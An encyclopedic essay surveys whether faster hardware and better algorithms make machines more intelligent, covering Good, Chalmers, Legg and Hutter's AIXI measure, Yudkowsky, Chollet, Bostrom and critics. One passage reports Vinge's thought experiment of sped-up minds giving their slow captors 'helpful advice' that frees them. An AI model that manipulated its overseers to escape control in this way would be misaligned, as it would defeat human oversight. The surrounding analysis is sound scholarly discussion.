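# Do better algorithms and faster hardware make machines more intelligent? The case made in transhumanist and AI forecasting writing, and its critics

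## The claim and the three forms it takes

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people. According to a standard encyclopedia account, the two causes of improvement in machine intelligence are faster computation and better algorithms, which can operate independently but also strengthen each other. Many transhumanists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters likewise conclude from faster computers and better programs that machines are getting more intelligent, or soon will.

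The encyclopedia's editors credit the idea to the philosopher David Chalmers, but that attribution is doubtful. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the words "logically independent" to describe two hypothetical runaway processes. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. He means that either explosion could happen without the other. He does not name speed and algorithms as two causes of intelligence. A few pages later he assumes that a gain in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as a gain in intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the encyclopedia's version.

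### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine does or can do. Engineers count it in operations, or in operations per second when they mean a machine's speed. Adding up a restaurant bill with twelve items takes eleven additions, so a diner who does one addition a second finishes in eleven seconds. For neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections change during training, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part.

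An algorithm is the method a machine follows. To find a word in a dictionary of 100,000 entries, for example, a reader can start at the first entry and read on, or open the book in the middle, see which half the word must be in, and keep halving. In a system that learns from data, the algorithm includes the network's design, the training procedure and the way people run the trained model.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Finding a word in a dictionary of 100,000 words takes about 50,000 looks on average if you read from the start, and at most 17 if you repeatedly halve the section left to search, so halving is roughly 3,000 times as efficient. In a pocket dictionary of 1,000 words, the two methods take about 500 looks and at most 10, so halving is only about 50 times as efficient. Efficiency gains therefore depend on the problem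 and its size, and a forecaster's single number for the progress of algorithms in general doesn't show that variation.

Forecasters often combine hardware and methods in one figure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. A laboratory with ten times the physical compute of the base year, and methods that need a quarter of the calculation for the same result, has forty times the effective compute. This figure measures calculation: the laboratory can do what would have taken forty times the hardware with the base year's methods. The dispute is over whether a system built with that compute would be forty times as intelligent, slightly more intelligent, or no more intelligent at all.

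### Who makes the claim

Transhumanists hope to use technology to expand human minds, and many of them also hope to build machine minds greater than any human one. Forecasters try to predict when machines will gain particular abilities, often from trends in computing. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known person who does both. In *Turing's Prophecy*, he traces the trend in computing back to the card-based machines of the 1890 census. He reports that every calculator and computer since then falls on "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. Each step up the axis of such a chart multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, so a straight line means steady exponential growth.

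A forecaster needs a further premise to get from hardware growth to a mind, and writers have used different ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI depended on an estimate of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain. In a 1996 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and gave up the argument from hardware. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide to dates because he saw software as the main bottleneck.

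The basic argument predates all of these forecasts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

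The argument works only if better design keeps yielding more intelligence. A machine can also be better because it is cheaper, uses less power, or does the same calculations faster, and a long run of such improvements need not add up to an intelligence explosion. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than people do, but the definition leaves open whether there are much more intelligent machines that it could design.

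Good supports the claim with a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

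Good (1962) had already estimated the cost of several levels of machine intelligence this way in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal handicapped by its small brain. After that, many times the expense would probably buy the latent intelligence of a baby, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would buy that of the baby Newton. He did not derive these figures, which rest on the idea that once a design works, the machine only has to be made larger to become more intelligent.

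Good was more cautious in his endnotes. He allowed that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", much as firms and countries can grow too large, and that this would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, including that the human head could not be much larger without making people top-heavy. In another note he passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading when the networks have too few components. Good had therefore considered both that a design might fail when made too large and that it might show its worth only when large, but he had no large networks to test which was right.

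Good did not think machinery was enough either. He wrote in 1965 that to design an ultraintelligent machine, "we need to understand more about the human brain or ...". His example was memory. Computers could already store ten million statements, which he took to be more than anyone learns in a lifetime, but they could not recall the right one as well as people could.

### Strong, middle and weak

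The claim that compute and algorithms raise intelligence can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The strong claim is that intelligence is an amount of computation, so more compute is more intelligence. But a computer that repeats one useless step all day can do as much calculation as one that proves theorems, which counts against the claim because only the second solves problems. Similarly, a machine that looks up a word by reading a dictionary from the first entry does thousands of times the work of one that repeatedly halves the section left to search, yet both find the same word. A defender could reply that only useful computation counts. But usefulness depends largely on the method, so the defender would be conceding that more than the amount matters.

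The middle claim is that giving more compute to a suitable method reliably makes the resulting system more intelligent. This is more modest and much harder to dismiss. Good's ladder from lizard to Newton is a version of it that includes prices. The evidence against it would be a series of systems, built by one method with more and more compute, whose general cognitive ability (the capacity to do well across many different and unfamiliar tasks) levelled off or never rose. But if "suitable" just means that a method improves with compute, no result could count against the claim, because every failure would show only that the method was unsuitable. A defender therefore has to name the method before it is given more compute.

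The weak claim is that more compute lets researchers find better methods sooner, and that those methods raise intelligence. A researcher who can test a hundred variants of an idea in a week will probably find a good one before a colleague who can test two. The claim would be doubtful if groups with far more compute turned out to find the important methods no sooner than groups with little. Good held something close to it in 1962. He wrote that work on AI was speeding up through improvements in computers and in programming techniques, "especially the latter". Researchers could by then modify a program in minutes instead of weeks, and he expected the work to expand exponentially over the following eight years. He guessed wrongly that machines beyond Newton would arrive in 1978, so the faster pace of research did not make him a reliable judge of what it would achieve.

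The strong claim implies the middle one, because if compute is intelligence, then adding compute to any method is enough to make a machine more intelligent. The weak claim could be true even if every method known today had a limit that more hardware couldn't overcome, as long as the hardware helped someone find the next method.

The differences matter most for forecasting. Suppose Kurzweil's straight line continues. On the strong claim, a forecaster can read future intelligence off the chart. On the middle claim, she also needs a measured relation between compute and ability for a particular method, and a reason to expect that relation to hold beyond the measured range. On the weak claim, she can use the chart to estimate roughly how many experiments researchers will be able to run, but not when one will succeed. Evidence for the weak claim is therefore a poor basis for the dated predictions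 that the strong claim would allow, even when both arguments rest on the same hardware trend.

### The opposite pole

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker disputed the claim in 2008, while dismissing the idea of a coming singularity: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Taken alone, the remark contradicts little beyond the strong claim. People who hold the middle claim already accept that processing power needs a suitable method, and people who hold the weak claim accept that somebody has to find that method first.

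Pinker gives the remark a fuller argument in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He accepts the idea of intelligent machines and holds that information processing is sufficient to explain intelligence in brains and computers alike. But he rejects the view that intelligence is a single power that a system can have in any quantity. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning many modules, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. He argues that this knowledge comes from forming explanations and testing them against reality, one domain at a time, and that the testing can go no faster than events in the physical world. This is why he writes that "understanding does not obey Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

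This objection applies more widely than the pixie dust remark, because it is a problem for the weak claim as well as the middle one. If a test takes a month because a crop takes a month to grow, a faster processor won't produce the result any sooner. But in chess or mathematics, a machine can check much of its work by calculation alone, so the physical world imposes hardly any delay. Pinker's argument is best read as identifying a limit on compute that applies to only some domains.

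Despite his slogans, Pinker also concedes that many of the successes of machine learning came from "the brute-force power of faster chips and Bigger Data" and not from a better understanding of how intelligence works. For single tasks, this is very close to the middle claim. But he denied that the systems had breadth, calling each an "idiot savant" with little ability to leap to problems its makers had not set it up to solve. He was describing the systems of the late 2010s, before general-purpose language models came into wide use, so his description cannot settle whether more compute has since produced the breadth he found missing.

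Both sides argue from definitions of intelligence, thought experiments about faster minds, and comparisons between computers and brains. More direct evidence comes from performance records in chess and other tasks, experiments that vary the compute or training method, and tests of current systems. Surveys of AI researchers indicate how the field interprets this evidence.

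## What these writers mean by intelligence

Whether more compute raises intelligence depends partly on how a writer defines it. If intelligence is an amount of calculation, more compute raises it by definition. If it is success at tasks, researchers have to test whether machines with more compute succeed more often. If it is success relative to the resources used, extra compute can lower it. Few well-known definitions make intelligence an amount of calculation, even among writers who expect a great deal from faster computers.

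### Reward across all environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the most exact definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions from psychology and AI and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, each time an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their example games, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess.

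They then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Σ means a sum over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

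Suppose only three environments exist, each with a left and a right button and rewards that halve every round. In the first, the left button gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the first press earns nothing, and after that the agent earns a reward only by switching buttons. The third is Legg and Hutter's playground slide, where the agent can press left to rest at the bottom for a small reward or press right to climb. Climbing earns nothing that round, but the slide down in the next round earns sixteen times what resting would have earned. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, although real ones would be much longer. One agent always presses left, and another reads the rules, which each environment displays at the start, and plays perfectly.

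| Environment | Weight | Reward for always pressing left | Reward for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching pays | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Slide | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.252 | 0.385 |

Perfect play on the slide adds only about 0.01 to the total, because the slide has a small weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue could only play chess. They rank Deep Blue below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

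The formula has no term for time or calculation. If the perfect player ran on a processor a thousand times as fast, it would still score 0.385, because the environment waits for each action. More compute raises the score only if it leads the agent to act differently, as when a chess program looks further ahead and finds a better move. This clarifies how compute affects the score, but it is also a weakness in the model, which leaves out cases where delay itself does harm, such as a driver who decides too slowly and crashes.

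Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. They collected other definitions, including one by Kurzweil, who measures the capacity of brains and computers in calculations per second but defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Legg and Hutter call adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if resources are unavoidably limited, a definition needn't say so, and if they aren't, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful computer was intelligent just because it used so many resources. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller.

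### AIXI and the price of approximating it

Hutter had already defined an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment μ a probability equal to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that made the observation unlikely, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments still possible. In the three-environment case with the rules hidden, AIXI would press left first, because the most likely environment gives a reward for that. That press would identify the environment, since the reward would be 1/2, 0 or 1/32 depending on which environment it was.

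No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for an environment, a machine would have to know whether each shorter program ever finishes, and no program can work that out in every case. The score has the same problem, which is why Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped to write, describes algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve as compute and running time increase. The middle claim is therefore mathematically true of these algorithms. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. There are twice as many possible programs of 21 bits as of 20, so a machine that tries every program up to a given length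 must roughly double its compute to handle one more bit. A million times the compute adds only about twenty bits. Planning has a similar problem: with two buttons to choose from, each further step of looking ahead doubles the number of sequences to compare. If computers doubled in power every two years, a machine of this kind would gain one bit every two years, far too slowly for an intelligence explosion.

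Genewein and colleagues write that giving naive search more compute fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently. They also think that training a large model to predict internet-scale data can be seen as a rough but feasible approximation to the ideal, which improves with scale. They call the arguments that current methods can reach superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive".

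The formula also poses a problem for equating intelligence with calculation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that if later rewards count for less and less, a long enough table of AIXI's opening moves would score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. An agent using that table would look up its moves and calculate almost nothing, though someone would still have to fill in the table. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of case, saying that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

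### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) depends on the reference machine. For many purposes the choice of machine matters little, because one machine can run another's programs using a translator, and the same translator works for every program. If the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines raises no environment's complexity by more than 20 bits. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so the switch can reduce that weight to about a millionth of what it was.

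Leike and Hutter give an extreme example, an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to none. They then pick weights that give this environment 99.9 percent of the total. Every agent that takes the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. With a related construction, they prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the top score on some reference machine. AIXI built for one machine can score close to zero on another. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

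Legg and Hutter had seen part of the problem in 2007 and responded by allowing only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. In the 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which in effect lets people's interests set the weights.

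The measure is still partly useful for the question about compute. On any fixed reference machine, a good enough approximation of that machine's AIXI still scores close to the top. But there is no neutral way to say how much more intelligent one system is than another, or sometimes even which one is more intelligent.

Other critics object to the weights even when the machine is a sensible choice. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. A system that used enormous compute to master law or molecular biology might hardly raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting, though it supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many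 environments.

### Results divided by cost

Yudkowsky's definition leads to a very different conclusion about raw compute. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) notes that good outcomes are rare among possible ones. Almost no arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms, for example, is a car. To measure how well a process hits such small targets, he takes the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, and counts how many times the full set of possibilities must be halved to reach that share. Each halving is one bit of optimization power, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

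That measures power. To get intelligence, he divides power by the resources used. Suppose a machine finds the best of 1,024 engine designs by testing all of them. It has exerted 10 bits of optimization power in 1,024 tests. A second machine that finds the same design in 32 tests has the same power but is 32 times as efficient. If the first machine gets about a thousand times the compute, it can test 1,048,576 designs and find the best of those. Its power doubles to 20 bits, but its intelligence by this measure, in bits per test, falls to roughly one five-hundredth of what it was.

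Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher proposing to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He compares this to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when those lines are really a resource they use. A commenter on the post similarly notes that if time and resources are not counted, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. In a follow-up post of October 2008, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky also allows dividing performance by the amount of optimization that went into the system beforehand. He requires success across domains, which excludes a device that does a single job perfectly with few resources.

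Legg and Hutter's rat is a counterexample to dividing by resources. If a rat matched a person on every problem with a far smaller brain, it would be much more intelligent than the person on Yudkowsky's account, but most people would probably call them equally intelligent. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a later post on the same forum, LessWrong, objects for a different reason. The commenter argues that a resource is something an agent could have spent on another goal, so efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. Taken together, an agent's final goals leave nothing else to save resources for.

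Yudkowsky writes that the idea of a powerful optimization process is enough for discussing an AI that could greatly help or harm humanity, so his warnings do not depend on dividing optimization power by the resources used. Such a process can be dangerous even if it is wasteful. Hardware can therefore add to the power that concerns him, even though he denies that it is a measure of intelligence.

### Learning new skills

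In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also treats intelligence as a form of efficiency, in his case efficiency in learning. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it picks up new skills across a range of tasks, adjusted for its priors (what it has built in before it starts), its experience (the practice or data it receives) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (roughly how much each new task differs from anything the system has met). He designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests around this idea. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler version, the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learner needed.

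Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. One solves 90% of the puzzles after seeing 20 examples, and the other needs 20,000 examples to do as well. An engineer then gives the slower learner ten times the compute and 200,000 examples, and it solves 95%. It is now more skilled than the first system, but the way it learns has not improved. Chollet warns that unlimited priors or experience can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has hardly any power to generalize.

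Chollet does not control for compute, however, so extra compute can raise intelligence more easily under his definition than under Yudkowsky's. If a larger model learned the same puzzle from 500 examples, it would be more intelligent in Chollet's sense, however much electricity it used. To show that compute raises intelligence in this sense, a researcher therefore has to hold data and prior knowledge fixed. A higher test score after training on ten times the data would not be enough.

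Legg and Hutter's score is also higher for agents that learn fast, which they call being "data efficient", because an agent that needs fewer attempts loses less reward. But they deduct nothing for built-in knowledge, so an agent that starts with all the answers gets the top score. Chollet's correction is sensible for predicting how a system will cope with something new, but it is more doubtful as an account of everything people mean by intelligence. An experienced doctor who has stopped learning, for example, still seems intelligent when she makes a difficult diagnosis. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

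### Outperforming people, and arguing without a measure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, defines a superintelligence by performance alone, as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". It doesn't matter how much of that performance comes from hardware, data or built-in knowledge. More compute counts if it improves performance, and only experience can show whether it does. A chess computer like Deep Blue doesn't qualify, however much compute it has, because it performs well in only one domain. The definition sets a threshold but provides no scale, so forecasters can't use it to measure how much intelligence a tenfold increase in compute has added.

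Genewein and colleagues set a similar but more concrete threshold for artificial superintelligence. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They add that it should do the same work in less time, perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Legg and Hutter's formula gives no credit for finishing early, but here a faster processor could help a system meet the threshold with no change in the quality of its answers. More compute helps almost automatically with this speed requirement, as long as the work consists of calculation rather than waiting for experiments.

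Chalmers tries to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence. His version of the intelligence explosion requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Skill at designing AI programs might be one. He also supposes that other abilities people care about, such as mathematical or scientific ability, increase along with this capacity. If both suppositions are true, those abilities will increase too, and nobody has to decide whether any of them counts as intelligence.

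This makes the argument clearer, because it no longer depends on a disputed word. But the argument includes compute only as one possible way of raising the capacity in question, and each supposition needs its own evidence. A program could become steadily better at designing programs like itself without becoming any better at medicine. In people, technical skills often go together with other skills, but this may not be true of machines.

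### Whether there is a single scale

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He argued that it has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly thought that human minds, too, were a particular mix of abilities suited to human life rather than general-purpose. His view is close to Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of gadgets. If he is right, more compute can improve many separate abilities, but there is no single thing called intelligence that it increases.

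A proof by Leike and Hutter partly supports Kelly. They show that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, they can construct an environment that rewards exactly its behavior and punishes everything else. Ranking agents across all environments therefore requires deciding which environments matter more, and people can disagree about that. But the proof depends on contrived environments that nobody will ever meet. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full range too broad could restrict it to tasks of present or future human interest. One system could well beat another at nearly all of those tasks, which would give "smarter" a clear enough meaning.

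Defenders of a single scale can also point to human test scores. Legg and Hutter note that people who do well at reasoning also tend to do well at language, spatial thinking and recognizing patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed these positive correlations to a general factor, g. The correlations are good evidence that human abilities are related, but the abilities can still differ. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialized abilities below it. A person can have a high g and also an especially good musical sense.

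But the correlations come from comparing people, whose brains have much the same design. They do not show that a squirrel, a person and a computer differ in the amount of one common quantity. Legg and Hutter themselves doubt that tests designed for people can measure machines. A machine might combine separate algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ score, and be almost useless at anything else. Finding out whether abilities rise together in AI systems as compute increases therefore requires testing those systems, not just extrapolating from human data.

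In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write about capability and power instead of intelligence. They use "capability" for what a system can do and "power" for the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. How much a capable AI system can change also depends on the tools and permissions that people give it, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that compute makes these systems more capable without concluding that they will take control of anything.

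## Thought experiments about faster minds, and the limits of speed

Several writers have explored what extra speed would do for a mind by imagining a human-level mind that runs much faster but is otherwise unchanged. These thought experiments don't measure any machine, but they help distinguish what speed provides from what requires something else.

### A year in half a minute

A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year's worth of thought and experience in about 31.6 seconds, and about 114 years' worth in an hour. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that engineers could design minds of this kind, to which an hour might seem as long as a human lifetime.

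The factor of a million comes from comparing parts. Minsky pointed out that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. The online introduction *what is singularity* (2010) puts the speed of signals along the fastest neurons at 150 meters per second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. It adds that most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, while chips of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. But a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and a chip does much less than that in one cycle. An engineer therefore can't tell from figures for parts how fast a whole artificial mind would run.

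Minsky's remarks on memory suggest why speed might not be enough. He cited a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which nobody learned and retained more than about two bits of information per second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky thought brains could perhaps keep learning for several more centuries but must eventually reach a limit, so people would need more capacity as well as longer lives. Faster minds would need more capacity too, because at a millionfold speed five centuries pass in under four and a half hours, and a sped-up copy of a human brain might be full by then.

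In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky used the speed-up to argue about the pace of progress. He supposed that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as capable as those researchers then take over the work. The computers need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four years, after which computing speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky called even this "fairly pessimistic", because it improved only the speed of thought and not its quality.

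The economist Robin Hanson criticized the passage in an email debate on the Extropians list, a transhumanist forum (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He also did not expect that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve that time. A defender could answer that speeding up one researcher is different from adding a second, who has to coordinate with the first. Damien Sullivan, another participant, made a point that is harder to answer. Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the feedback existed, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive.

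Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, and that the scenario left out "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". He still defended it as a minimum case for how quickly things could change. By his account, the calculation is about the pace of progress and includes no argument that faster minds would be more intelligent.

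### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. He thought that over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity", a real advantage that consists entirely of having more time.

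Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster, and gave the example of a dog. A dog's mind sped up a millionfold would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

In theory, though, any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so a simple mind might eventually reproduce the thoughts of a better one. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, allows that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilization. But the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, because the notebooks would contain the better method and the extra time would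 only let the ant carry it out. It is also unclear how the ant would have come to use them so well.

Vinge's dog is good evidence that speed can't supply a missing ability. It is weaker evidence about people, who can write down their results, correct them and build on them. People could accomplish a great deal in a thousand subjective years even if nobody became any cleverer. Vinge made a similar concession in the debate with Finney and colleagues when he discussed uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that uploads "would not become much greater within themselves" if engineers only raised the clock rate, although to the outside world they would be superhuman in a way.

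In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that a mind sped up a millionfold could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group across many general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, much as people think better than chimpanzees.

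Once a human-level program exists, faster hardware can speed it up and more hardware can run more copies of it. Compute therefore leads fairly directly to speed superintelligence, and also to collective superintelligence if the copies can work well together. Sullivan suggested in 1998 that companies were collectively superintelligent, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, though Bostrom later set the bar higher than any existing company. Compute does not lead as directly to quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the other two, but that speed or numbers might not solve some problems directly, as an office building full of hack writers might never produce a great novel.

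Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether a sped-up society would be more intelligent or only faster. In his scenario, which Genewein and colleagues summarize, digital minds live in a virtual world and keep collecting hardware to run it. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants may notice only that the physical world has slowed greatly. Their conversations, inventions and mistakes would be the same as before. If they ran a million times faster, an outside observer would see them do 19,000 years of work in a week and might well call the society brilliant.

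Nobody in that society has become more intelligent by the measure that Hutter designed with Legg, which ignores time, though the society has improved enormously by a definition that counts what a system achieves by a deadline. People who disagree about what "intelligent" means can still agree about what the society would produce, and many forecasts depend only on that output. But a forecaster who expects new kinds of understanding, not just more of the familiar kind of work, needs a further argument.

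### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the most careful version of such an argument. In outline:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
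4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, but he thinks programming and machine learning probably are. More compute could extend a method, as when engineers train a larger version of the same network, but only if the added compute makes the resulting systems more intelligent. This step therefore depends on either the middle claim or a better algorithm.

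The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's argument that each generation of machines could design a better one. For this process to produce much greater intelligence, each machine must exceed its designer by at least some fixed ratio. Chalmers gets that ratio from his proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers thinks shrinking gains are unlikely, because even the fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large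 difference in what they designed, since Turing's work led to the computer. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a narrow range of ability and relies on one exceptional man, so it can't show that the returns stay proportionate far above the human range. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that they do, citing evidence about the returns to computing power.

Chalmers imagines a series of machines that each need two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's calculation, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, though Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process.

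The doubling of speed determines how soon each generation arrives, but the 10% gain in intelligence is a separate assumption. If the gains shrank instead, the machines at the end of the four years would be enormously fast but only 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on the proportionality thesis, however fast the machines become.

### Intelligence as search

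Genewein and colleagues examine a more direct way that compute could increase intelligence, an idea they trace to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Learning can be seen as a search through possible models for one that fits the data, and planning as a search through possible futures for a good one. If search is central to intelligence, more compute increases intelligence by allowing more search.

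Searching longer by brute force usually fails, even in chess, which weakens this argument. Genewein and colleagues credit the gains to more efficient search. Suppose a planner chooses among 30 options at every step. To look ten steps ahead, it has to compare 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer a million times as fast would let it look only four steps further in the same time.

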